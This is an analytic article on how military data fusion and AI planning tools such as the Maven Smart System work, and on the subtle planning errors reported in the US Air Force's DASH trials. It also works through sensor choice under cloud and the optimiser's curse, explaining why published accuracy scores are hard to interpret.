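# Errors of AI in Military Data Fusion and Planning, and How They Might Be Caught

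## How military data fusion and AI planning tools work

Data fusion combines data from several sensors or other sources into one estimate of what is there, where it is and what it is doing. Armed forces rely on it because every sensor leaves gaps. For example, radar gives an object's position but rarely its identity, and a camera that could identify the object is useless in thick cloud. AI planning tools use the fused estimate to propose a course of action (COA), a plan for which forces do what, when and with what equipment. Both kinds of software count as decision-support systems when a person formally makes the decision.

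The mathematics of data fusion is much older than the current wave of AI. The University of Bonn's *What is Sensor Data and Information Fusion?* traces it back to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who estimated the orbit of the lost planetoid Ceres from a few noisy measurements, and names air defence against missiles and low-flying bombers as the earliest large application. Air defence is still the easiest place to see how the parts fit together, so the example here is one unknown aircraft.

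### From radar echo to decision

When a coastal radar receives an echo, software first has to work out whether it comes from an aircraft or from waves, birds or rain. If the echo appears to come from an aircraft, the system records a detection with a time, a direction, a distance and a margin of error. An image-recognition model, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, does the same job for camera images. It marks a patch of pixels and attaches a label, such as "aircraft", and a score.

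Seconds later the radar reports again, and a ship's radar reports something a kilometre from the first position. Tracking software must decide which reports refer to the same object, a problem engineers call association. It predicts where each known object should be by now and pairs each new report with the prediction it fits best. From the paired reports it builds a track, the running record of one object's position, speed and identity. It usually updates the track with a Kalman filter, which combines the prediction with the new measurement and gives more weight to the less uncertain of the two. When several aircraft fly close together, multiple-hypothesis tracking can keep alternative pairings open until later reports favour one of them. These methods are all statistical, and many are decades old.

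The next step is to identify the track. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries the aircraft and reads a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply either. Software can also compare the track with filed flight plans or with the label from a camera. Once a person or software has assigned an identity, Link 16, the radio data network that US and allied ships and aircraft share, sends it to everyone else on the network, generally without the raw measurements behind it.

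Suppose the aircraft now leaves its airway, turns towards a group of warships and descends. This could be a navigation mistake or an attack. Sensors can't measure intent, so analysts infer it from how the aircraft's movements relate to the ships, other traffic and recent events. Language models are now used for this because they can read many reports and write a paragraph on what the aircraft is probably doing.

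The possible responses range from watching a little longer, to making a radio call or sending a fighter to look, to putting the ships' defences on alert. A planning tool may draft or rank these options. An officer then chooses one, perhaps within minutes, based on a picture that several layers of software have assembled from other people's sensors.

### The JDL levels

Engineers' standard way of dividing up this chain is a model of data fusion that the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US government committee that oversaw defence research, produced in the late 1980s. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who include some of its makers, say of the model, "We made it up." But *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) still calls it the de facto standard. The last column below shows roughly where today's AI tools fit.

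| Level | What it estimates | The unknown aircraft | Typical tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, signal | Patterns in raw signals or pixels | Is the echo more than noise? | Signal processing, image recognition |
| 1, object | Position, speed and identity of one thing | One track, 400 knots, type unknown | Statistical tracking, image recognition |
| 2, situation | Relationships among things | It has left its airway and is heading for the ships | Language models that summarise reports |
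| 3, impact | Likely actions and their consequences | It could be over the ships in eight minutes | Simulation, language models |
| 4, process | How well the system itself is working, and what it should do next | One radar is out of alignment; point a camera at the track | Optimisers that assign sensors |

The boundaries between some levels are unclear. Judging intent falls under two of them. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, lists intent among the relationships of Level 2, while Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* puts threat assessment in Level 3. Level 4 originally covered matching resources to tasks, but Steinberg and his co-authors now prefer to separate estimating the world from managing one's own forces and sensors. On that view, an optimiser that assigns fighters is a management tool that uses the output of data fusion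 but does no fusion itself. Other researchers have added a Level 5 for the human user. The preprint *Reclassifying Fusion* counts at least ten naming schemes in concurrent use, so "Level 2" may mean quite different things in different documents.

A system also need not work through the levels in numerical order. Llinas and colleagues point out that it can run Level 3 directly on Level 1 tracks, and Steinberg and colleagues note that machine learning may infer a situation straight from measurements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in robotics towards end-to-end models, which blur the old boundaries between perception, estimation and planning. If a model goes from pixels to "hostile formation" in one step, a reviewer looking for errors may have no intermediate track to inspect.

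### Two ways to produce a course of action

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into four standard steps: mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis by wargame or simulation, and the final choice of a COA. Software can help with each step. Two very different kinds of program are available for COA development, and they fail in different ways.

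A language model writes a plan one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far: the commander's order, the weather report, the list of units and whatever part of the plan already exists. If the weather report includes a line that fog will close the northern airfield at 0600, the model is less likely to write "launch from the northern airfield at 0610", but it still can. Other text may make those words more probable, for example if the northern airfield is nearer, the order stresses speed, and the nearest fighter goes first in most of the plans in the training data. The line about fog can also be missing from the model's input, either because the documents are longer than the model can take in at once or because an earlier summary left it out. Stronger models generally lose fewer constraints, and they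 can check their own drafts, but the check comes from the same kind of process as the draft.

An optimiser is a program that searches for the best solution to a problem that someone has written down as numbers. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if aircraft $i$ takes task $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $t_{ij}$ be the minutes it would need to get there. The program then looks for

$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{j} t_{ij}x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij}=1 \ \text{for each task}, \quad \sum_j x_{ij}\le 1 \ \text{for each aircraft.}$$

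An optimiser might have to assign two fighters, one to inspect the unknown aircraft and one to escort a transport. The northern fighter needs 12 minutes for the inspection and 20 for the escort, while the southern one needs 18 and 15. The total is 27 minutes if the northern fighter inspects and the southern one escorts, and 38 minutes the other way round. The optimiser picks the first assignment, which has the lowest possible total.

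That problem doesn't account for fog. To include it, someone has to add a constraint, $x_{ij}\le w_i$, where $w_i$ is 0 when aircraft $i$'s airfield is closed, and connect $w_i$ to a current weather report. With the constraint, only one fighter is available for two tasks, so the program returns no plan, which is inconvenient but obvious to everyone. Without it, the program returns the 27-minute plan, which is optimal for the problem as written but can't be carried out because fog has closed an airfield.

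Designers can combine a language model with a formal tool, for instance by having the model turn a written order into constraints for an optimiser, or by running a checking program over the model's draft. This helps with every constraint that reaches the formal tool, but the tool cannot catch violations of a constraint that the language model omitted or that nobody encoded. Speed is therefore a poor measure of such systems. The US Air Force's planning trials also scored plans for viability, meaning whether experts judged them workable under the actual conditions.

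### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

It is hard to tell how far armed forces have adopted these tools because, as Park and colleagues observe, most planning systems are secret. The best-documented exception is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining intelligence data and supporting targeting decisions. Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, an effort the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces.

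*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of Maven. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into a single map. Image-recognition models find objects in drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around them, and analysts can confirm or correct the labels. A separate algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could respond, using criteria such as time, distance and fuel. Language-model tools answer questions about documents that users upload, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven therefore has tools for nearly every row of the JDL table, and for the management side as well.

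Use of Maven has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an October 1 agreement lets the whole Marine Corps have accounts, which were previously limited to selected commands; officials also said about 6 million pages of text pass through the system each day. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes Maven's spread into logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Officials often cite the number of targets struck with Maven's help, which Harper puts at 13,000 in 38 days, but this number does not measure accuracy.

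Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other tools, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff used to move detections between systems by hand, which was slow and surely led to copying mistakes, but it also meant that a person saw the data at each transfer. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than two thousand. The exercise figures don't show whether 20 people notice as many oddities as two thousand.

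The language models underlying Maven have changed within the year. The first was Anthropic's Claude, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. Anthropic then refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was telling reporters that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list: xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, with users who build applications choosing among them. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced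 Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports his assurance that the switch had no operational impact. Both men have an interest in a smooth transition, and Michael's evidence was that users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok faster, which doesn't show how often the models make errors. Two officers asking Maven the same question may now be using different models with different weaknesses.

The office in charge, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to an announcement carried by Newsroom America. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported that experts had called for the office to publish more, as it did under its old name.

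### Where an error can enter

Each step between the radar echo and the officer's decision has its own way of going wrong.

- At detection, a faint object may fall below the threshold, or an image model may meet conditions that its training pictures did not include.
- At association, the software may merge two aircraft into one track or split one into two, and a single report that arrives by two routes may count as two.
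- At identification, a stale record or a misread silence may give the track the wrong label.
- In the judgement of intent, a language model may leave out the one report that points the other way, and the summary will read no worse for it.
- In planning, a constraint may drop out of a draft, or nobody may have encoded it.
- At the decision, the officer may trust a wrong output or reject a right one.

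Errors also arise between steps, because each component uses the latest output of the previous one, however old it is. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a small drone whose object detector runs about 30 times a second while its three-dimensional map updates only twice a second. The planner runs ten times a second, so it always works from information of different ages. The gap is a fraction of a second on a drone, but a headquarters map can show a radar track a few seconds old beside a database entry about a building that nobody has revisited for years, both as symbols on the same screen.

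## Subtle errors in AI-generated plans

A subtle error leaves a plan plausible, so finding it takes expertise or a check against outside facts. The 27-minute plan in the fog example contains one. It assigns two real fighters to two real tasks and adds up the minutes correctly, but it doesn't show that fog has closed an airfield. Only an officer who has seen the weather report will know to reject it.

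A blatant error is visible in the plan itself. For example, if a plan puts one fighter in two places at the same time, any careful reader or simple checking program can detect the contradiction.

Invented facts, often called hallucinations, can be blatant or subtle. It is easy to notice when a language model stations an aircraft carrier in a landlocked country, but an extra 50 kilometres in an aircraft's range is easy to miss because the number looks as plausible as the others in the plan. Many subtle errors, like the one in the 27-minute plan, involve no invented facts. David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, made a similar distinction in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, saying that only generative AI hallucinates but all AI models have problems with accuracy and bias.

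A plan can also work but be worse than an alternative. In the same example, the other way of assigning the two fighters takes 38 minutes of flying instead of 27. With both airfields open, that plan would fail only if it missed a deadline, for instance if a fighter had to inspect the unknown aircraft within 15 minutes, because the southern fighter needs 18. Judges who score plans only as viable or not viable will miss this difference, so a tool could get a perfect score without ever finding the best plan.

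### Hard cases

Suppose that a briefing written at midnight lists the northern airfield as open, fog closes the airfield at five, and a planning tool that has only the briefing proposes a launch at six. The tool reasoned correctly from the briefing, but the plan will still fail, and a call to the airfield would have shown why, so this is a subtle error of the whole system. A fresher weather feed would prevent it, but a better planning model wouldn't. Judges in a trial will detect the error only if they compare the plan with the conditions that morning rather than with the briefing.

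A missing fact can reasonably be counted as an error in a plan if someone could have established it before anyone acted. Fog that nobody could have foreseen is bad luck rather than an error. A plan can also contain an error and still succeed. If a tool ignores a sound forecast of fog and the fog happens to lift early, the aircraft take off on time, but the tool may ignore the next forecast too.

Whether an error is subtle also depends on who reads the plan, and the reader who matters is the person who has to approve it. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in a 2025 Air Force trial, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He might therefore miss a mistake about a destroyer's capabilities that would be obvious to a naval officer.

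Mucheberger thought such software was valuable because it proposes options that its users wouldn't have thought of, but users are least able to check those options. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued for starting with narrow uses. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he expected people to have a fairly good sense of what a narrow tool's results should look like, and so to be able to second-guess it.

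### The first two DASH trials

Much of the public evidence on errors in military AI planning comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas. Software teams build prototype tools on site. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, try the tools in simulated combat. The series follows an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in battle management. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, each decision in the model feeds the next. The three trials in 2025 covered three successive decisions: whether to act on an object, what to act with, and how to build a full course of action around that choice.

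In DASH-1, in April 2025, participants had to work out which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable for each object. Four companies and one Air Force team wrote software for this task. US and Canadian battle managers first went through a scenario without the software, then similar scenarios with it. Deb Henley, who writes the Air Force's official accounts of the series, reported initial results in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). Average decision time fell sevenfold, and the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the trial, said that machine errors were "on par with human error".

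The runs with software came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Cannon's claim of parity with people is also hard to interpret without a number. If Cannon meant that the error rate was the same, a tool that produces three times as many right answers also produces about three times as many wrong ones.

DASH-2 followed in July. The task, which the Air Force calls "match effectors", was to rank the available weapon systems for a given target. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools for this and tested them in 45-minute simulations, often with the developers sitting next to the battle managers.

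The best-known account of the results comes from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that runs the trials. At a conference in September 2025, he told reporters that AI tools had generated 10 COAs in "roughly eight seconds", while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the difference in speed at 400-fold. But General Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable COAs", and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

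His example was a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software had matched to a target without allowing for cloud, which can block infrared radiation. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* has the fullest version of his words. He offered it "just as an example" of the fine-tuning that the plans lacked, and he didn't say how many plans had such faults. Breaking Defense, paraphrasing him, described the errors as subtle rather than blatant. That description fits the example better than the word "hallucinations" does, since the weapon and the target could both be real.

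The U.S. Air Force's official release, published a few days earlier, was more positive. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley wrote that the software was about as accurate as people. She also reported that two vendors had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, and that "a single algorithm adjustment" would have raised one vendor's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Col. John Ohlund, who by then directed the team behind the trials, gave DefenseScoop the same figures.

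General Claude's remark and the release are consistent. People make unworkable plans too, so software can match them and still need checking. But the Air Force published no error rate for the people in DASH-2. The 70% figure is the only indication of how often any of the tools failed, and it means about three in ten of that vendor's recommendations were invalid.

If the planned repair, a single change, would have cut the share of invalid recommendations from about 30% to under 10%, one fault caused at least two-thirds of them. This fits General Claude's explanation that two weeks is too short to build in all the relevant factors "with all the checks and balances". It also means that a long list of options can be falsely reassuring. Two of the vendors averaged about 300 solutions per problem, but a tool with no information about cloud can make the same mistake in every solution that relies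 on an infrared sensor.

The release describes what the adjustment would have done, but no published result shows the corrected software reaching 90%. There were also problems beyond the algorithm. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. Companies also struggled to bring the various sources into a common format. If the software can't read a message, its plan leaves out that information, just as it would leave out a constraint that nobody encoded.

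### DASH-3 and the 97% score

DASH-3 was under way by the time General Claude spoke. Seven teams, again six from industry and one from the Air Force, worked with US, Canadian and British operators. This time the tools had to generate whole COAs, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes, for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel.

The results appear to reverse those of DASH-2. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that judges considered 48% of these "viable and tactically valid". The best tool produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of them met that standard.

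Ohlund himself warned against reading too much into this comparison. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, he described several conditions that affected the scores:

- **Unfamiliar problems.** The organisers took the operators "outside of their comfort zone" by giving them problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace, with an hour to solve them. Most had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
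- **Stand-in data.** Real performance data and command networks are classified, so the trial used unclassified approximations, which the operators didn't know.
- **Deliberate stress.** The organisers wanted people to work under time pressure, as they would in combat. The pressure had no effect on the software.
- **A reformatted briefing.** Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of weapon statistics. The company with the 97% score had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form that its software could use.

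The first three conditions probably lowered the human score, so 48% is a poor estimate of how planners do on familiar problems with their usual equipment. The comparison still has some value, because real wars also bring stress and unfamiliar problems, and the software had never seen this scenario either. Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered the briefing when they needed it, whereas the best tools retained all of it. That advantage should reduce one kind of subtle error, in which a tired planner reads about a condition and then overlooks it.

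The reformatting matters more for judging how the tool would perform in service. Since the DASH-2 teams had struggled with messages and data formats, careful preparation may explain much of the winner's score. A company can prepare 20 pages in advance, but new reports keep arriving during an operation, and a person or another program would have to convert each one correctly before the planning tool could use it.

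The two percentages also measure different things, since the 97% is for the best tool and the 48% is for the operators' options in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. If each tool produced only a few plans, the top score would also be partly due to luck.

The handling of weather makes DASH-3 even harder to compare with General Claude's account. The simulation couldn't fully model weather, so staff announced its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delayed flight. The military calls this "white carding". Henley doesn't explain whether these announcements reached the planning tools or influenced the judges. The 97% figure therefore doesn't establish that the tools had stopped making the cloud mistake, because the trial may never have tested them on it. Henley says the limitation applied to the whole DASH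 series, so the DASH-2 tools may have had no weather data. If so, their infrared plan was sound given the briefing, even though it was wrong for that day's weather.

Ohlund's statement that his team "didn't observe hallucinations" should also be read with caution. The release defines hallucinations broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, and by that definition the best tool must have produced some, since 3% of its plans failed. Ohlund presumably meant that his team saw no invented content. That is a good result, but the plans could still have left things out, as in General Claude's example.

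First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a US Air Force officer who began the trial as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. General Claude had also described plans as needing a little more work to become viable. Such a plan can be very useful to someone who knows what is missing, but it is more dangerous if mistaken for a finished one. A pass-or-fail score does not distinguish between a partly finished plan and a complete one.

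Opinions also differ on how soon the tools could enter service. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the trials, said in the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that the tools are "not perfect" but that participants would love to have them tomorrow. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He added that generating COAs is only one of 13 steps towards a plan forces can carry out.

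### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which joined the three decisions of 2025 into one chain. The first tool recommended what to do about an object, the second ranked the systems that could do it, and the third built COAs around the best matches. Each simulation used tools from different companies, linked by an "orchestrator", software from the Air Force Research Laboratory that passes data between them. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, and Space Force members worked alongside the battle managers for the first time. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) described the exchange of data between rival products as a major breakthrough.

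In a chain like this, a mistake by the first tool becomes an input to the next two. A COA can follow correctly from a wrong ranking, so a reviewer has to check the ranking as well as the COA. The published accounts of the trial don't report how often mistakes were passed along this way, or whether the operators could trace a bad plan back to the tool that caused it.

Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a single tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week of practice. He called the options accurate but gave no error rate. The operators looked for flaws in the tools' reasoning and reported them to developers who sat directly behind them. Frost saw "a remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of COAs in the second week, but gave no figures. The increase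 suggests that expert criticism can remove errors quickly, but also that the first week's plans were noticeably worse. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was continuing and that initial trends, of which he named only speed, strongly mirrored earlier successes.

Another DASH event took place in July 2026, and the Air Force reported on it in September. The Air Force Research Laboratory's solicitation, *Call 02 DASH* (2026), set a new task, "Posture and Sustain Assets", which included finding gaps, weighing trade-offs and assessing an opponent's possible counter-moves. But a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes tools that recommend actions against targets and generate COAs, so it isn't clear exactly what the participants tested. The awards were small,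 at an estimated maximum of $36,000 per participant. The tools are prototypes, and General Claude had said after DASH-2 that coding a tool for real use would take longer than two weeks.

Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that laboratory software at the July event assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, so that vendors and operators could see the metrics for each trial. Neither that account nor *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives figures for accuracy or errors.

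The scenarios are also becoming harder to score. The rules of engagement changed during the July event, and Ohlund said that future work would present ambiguous problems in which "there is no perfect answer". Such problems are more realistic than a choice between two known options. But if experts can reasonably disagree about the right plan, a single viability percentage will depend more on who judges the plans.

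### What the Air Force has not published

None of the Air Force's accounts of DASH-3 gives the number of plans behind the 97% or the 48%. The scale of DASH-2 is roughly known, but 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems test a tool in only about 20 situations. If the tool misreads one, hundreds of its solutions may be wrong for the same reason.

The scoring rules are missing too. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the solicitation for DASH-2, lists the questions the organisers wanted to answer, including how many decisions the human-machine teams would miss, how accurate their decisions would be and how confident the operators would feel. Neither the solicitation's public description nor the later releases explain what makes a plan correct. Outsiders can't tell whether the judges knew which plans came from software, whether they checked plans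 against the briefing or the full simulated situation, or whether a plan that needed one small change passed. Failing such plans could lower both scores in DASH-3, possibly by different amounts.

The Air Force also hasn't released the results of the other DASH-3 tools. They may have scored 95% or 40%, so a commander can't tell from one well-prepared product's 97% how a typical one would perform. The releases don't identify the companies or the models inside their tools, so nobody outside the programme can work out how much a newer model would change the scores.

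Academic benchmarks publish more of their method than the Air Force did for its trials, but they lack expert judges. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) introduces COA-Bench, a test with 50 templated planning cases and automatic scores for quality, agreement with doctrine and performance in a wargame check. The paper warns that these scores may reward plans "that would not survive expert review". It evaluates only simple programs that sample plans at random, and leaves a version based on a language model untested. The Air Force's use of expert judges is a considerable advantage for finding subtle errors, but the public can't inspect how they judged.

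### Kinds of error and what a reviewer would see

The only specific error General Claude described was an omitted condition. Other errors usually start earlier, in the picture of the situation a planning tool receives. The table uses the unknown aircraft and the foggy airfield to show how each kind of error would look to someone reviewing the plan.

| Kind of error | What has gone wrong | What a reviewer would see | What could reveal it |
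|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition | The plan takes no account of something that matters | A complete plan that never mentions the fog | The weather report, or an expert who asks about it |
| Stale fact | The plan relies on a record that used to be true | An airfield marked "open", perhaps with no date | The age of the record, or a call to the airfield |
| Wrong association | The software has attached a report to the wrong object | A smooth track carrying another aircraft's identity | The separate sensor reports behind the track |
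| Double counting | Reports with a common origin count as independent evidence | Two sources that appear to confirm each other | The origin of each report |
| Unwarranted confidence | The stated confidence is higher than the share of such answers that are right | "Hostile, 95%", in the same format as a well-founded label | A record of how often earlier answers at 95% were right |

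## Choosing the wrong sensor

The one faulty plan that General Claude described after DASH-2 relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Failing to account for the weather can also spoil an ordinary search for a boat, where the effect is easy to calculate. The calculation depends on the physics of the sensor, because weather and darkness affect each kind differently.

### What each sensor measures

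An optical camera records visible light, most of it sunlight that objects reflect. A thermal infrared camera records the heat radiation that objects emit, so it works at night, but an object at the same temperature as its surroundings barely stands out. Cloud droplets scatter or absorb both kinds of radiation.

Radar doesn't depend on light or heat from the scene. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* explains that it sends out a pulse of energy and records how much comes back. Because radar provides its own illumination, it works equally well by day and by night, according to NOAA CoastWatch's *Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery (NRCS)*. The pulse also passes through cloud because its wavelength, which ranges from centimetres to about a metre, is far longer than a cloud droplet is wide.

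Radar has more trouble with clutter, meaning unwanted signals from the surroundings.

| Sensor | Cloud and fog | Rain | Darkness | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | Block the view | Shortens the range | Leaves little to record | Backgrounds of similar colour or brightness |
| Thermal infrared camera | Thick cloud blocks the view | Weakens the signal and evens out temperatures | Little effect | Warm rocks, roofs and other heat sources |
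| Radar | Little effect at most wavelengths | Heavy rain weakens short wavelengths and returns echoes | No effect | Echoes from waves and ground, which can hide a small object |

No sensor is best in all conditions. *Comparison of Infrared and Millimeter-Wave Imager Performance in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Riely, 1997) compares infrared cameras with millimetre-wave imagers, which record natural radiation at wavelengths of a few millimetres. In clear air the infrared camera gives a sharper picture and works at longer range, while the millimetre-wave imager performs poorly beyond about two kilometres. In bad weather the millimetre-wave imager can be the better sensor. Riely gives the example of a drone flying at 1,000 metres and looking down through 300 metres of cloud. If just 50 metres of cloud cuts the infrared camera's chance of detecting a vehicle to below half, Riely counts the vehicle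 as undetectable by infrared, even though the millimetre-wave imager may lose almost no signal.

"Bad weather" is also too crude a category for a planning tool. Thick cloud would block both visible-light and infrared cameras. Haze badly degrades a ship's visible-light cameras but makes its infrared images more valuable, according to *Maritime situational awareness using adaptive multi-sensor management under hazy conditions* (2017). A rule that switched off every camera in poor visibility would turn off the infrared camera on a hazy day, when it is most useful.

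### What a sensor is worth

Sensor selection means choosing the sensor with the highest expected value of information under the conditions that will hold when it is used. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) gives the standard definition of that value as the increase in expected utility from having the extra information before choosing the best action. Under this definition, even accurate information has no value if it could not change which action is chosen.

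*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) compared two rules for choosing sensors in an experiment with a network of temperature sensors. Five sensors chosen for their expected information gain gave more accurate predictions than as many as 20 chosen by a rule that favours the most uncertain readings.

Suppose that a headquarters wants to know whether a small boat is in a bay. It can spare one aircraft, either one with an infrared camera or one with a radar. The camera detects the boat with probability 0.9 in clear air and 0.1 under cloud. The radar detects it with probability 0.7 in both. If $p$ is the chance of cloud, the chances of finding a boat that is there are

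$$V_{\text{camera}} = 0.9(1-p) + 0.1p = 0.9 - 0.8p, \qquad V_{\text{radar}} = 0.7.$$

A planning tool that ignores weather in effect sets $p$ to zero, compares 0.9 with 0.7 and picks the camera. At a 60% chance of cloud, the camera's true value is 0.42, which is 0.28 less than the radar's. The two sensors are equally good when $0.9 - 0.8p = 0.7$, which is at $p = 0.25$. The tool should switch to the radar once the chance of cloud exceeds 25%, even if clear sky is still more likely.

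The detection probability can be used as the value of information here only if a detection is worth the same from either sensor, false alarms are rare and the flights cost the same. The first assumption is often wrong, because a camera image may show the type of boat, which a radar echo usually won't. If the headquarters values a radar detection half as much as a camera detection, the radar's value drops to 0.35 and the camera is worth more until the chance of cloud reaches about 69%. The camera is then the right choice at a 60% chance of cloud, although it will probably find nothing. An officer who overrules that choice only because the forecast is poor would be wrong.

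### Why nobody notices

In this example, the tool outputs one line: "Search the bay with the infrared camera; probability of detection 0.9." The tool doesn't take weather as an input, so it outputs the same line under a clear sky and under solid cloud. A better tool that had checked the weather and found clear air would also output that line, so a reader can't tell from the text which of the three cases applies.

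The flight may not expose the mistake either. Suppose the staff think the boat is equally likely to be in the bay or elsewhere, and the camera finds nothing. If they believe the stated 0.9 chance of detection, Bayes' rule cuts the chance that the boat is in the bay from 50% to about 9%, and they will reasonably look elsewhere. But if cloud covered the bay, the camera had only a 0.1 chance of detecting a boat there, and the correct figure is about 47%. They would then have recorded a nearly uninformative search as strong evidence that the bay is empty.

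A weather forecaster would probably spot the problem by thinking about the whole path from the object to the sensor. FAS's *Atmospheric Effects on Electro-optics*, an Air Force training text, divides such a forecast into the contrast between the object and its background, the effect of the atmosphere on the image, and the performance of the sensor. The tool's 0.9 combines all three, so it doesn't show that the atmosphere was left at "clear".

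### The optimiser's curse

Trying to make up for such gaps by using software to generate more options can backfire. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows why. Every option's score is an estimate with some error. Even if the errors average out to zero, the option with the highest score is likely to be one whose error is favourable, so on average it will do worse than its score.

The proof is short. Let $\hat v$ be an option's estimated value and $v$ its true value, let $a$ be the top-ranked option and let $b$ be the one that is really best. Then

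$$\hat v_a - v_a \;\ge\; \hat v_a - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is truly at least as good as $a$, and the second because $a$ scores at least as high as $b$. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the first term, which is the amount by which the winner's score is too high, averages zero or more.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces this proof and Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. The winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. In DASH-2, General Claude reported three COAs from people and ten from software. If detection estimates are typically off by 0.05, the best of three would be overestimated by about 0.04 and the best of ten by about 0.08. For 300 options, roughly what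 two DASH-2 vendors averaged per problem, the excess would be about 0.14.

The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, though more slowly than the original paper reported. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, when three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the top-scoring option's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and that option is actually the best 73% of the time.

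*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the problem with inflated scores is an overly optimistic estimate of the result, rather than bad decisions. When all the scores are equally reliable, the option with the highest score is still the best guess.

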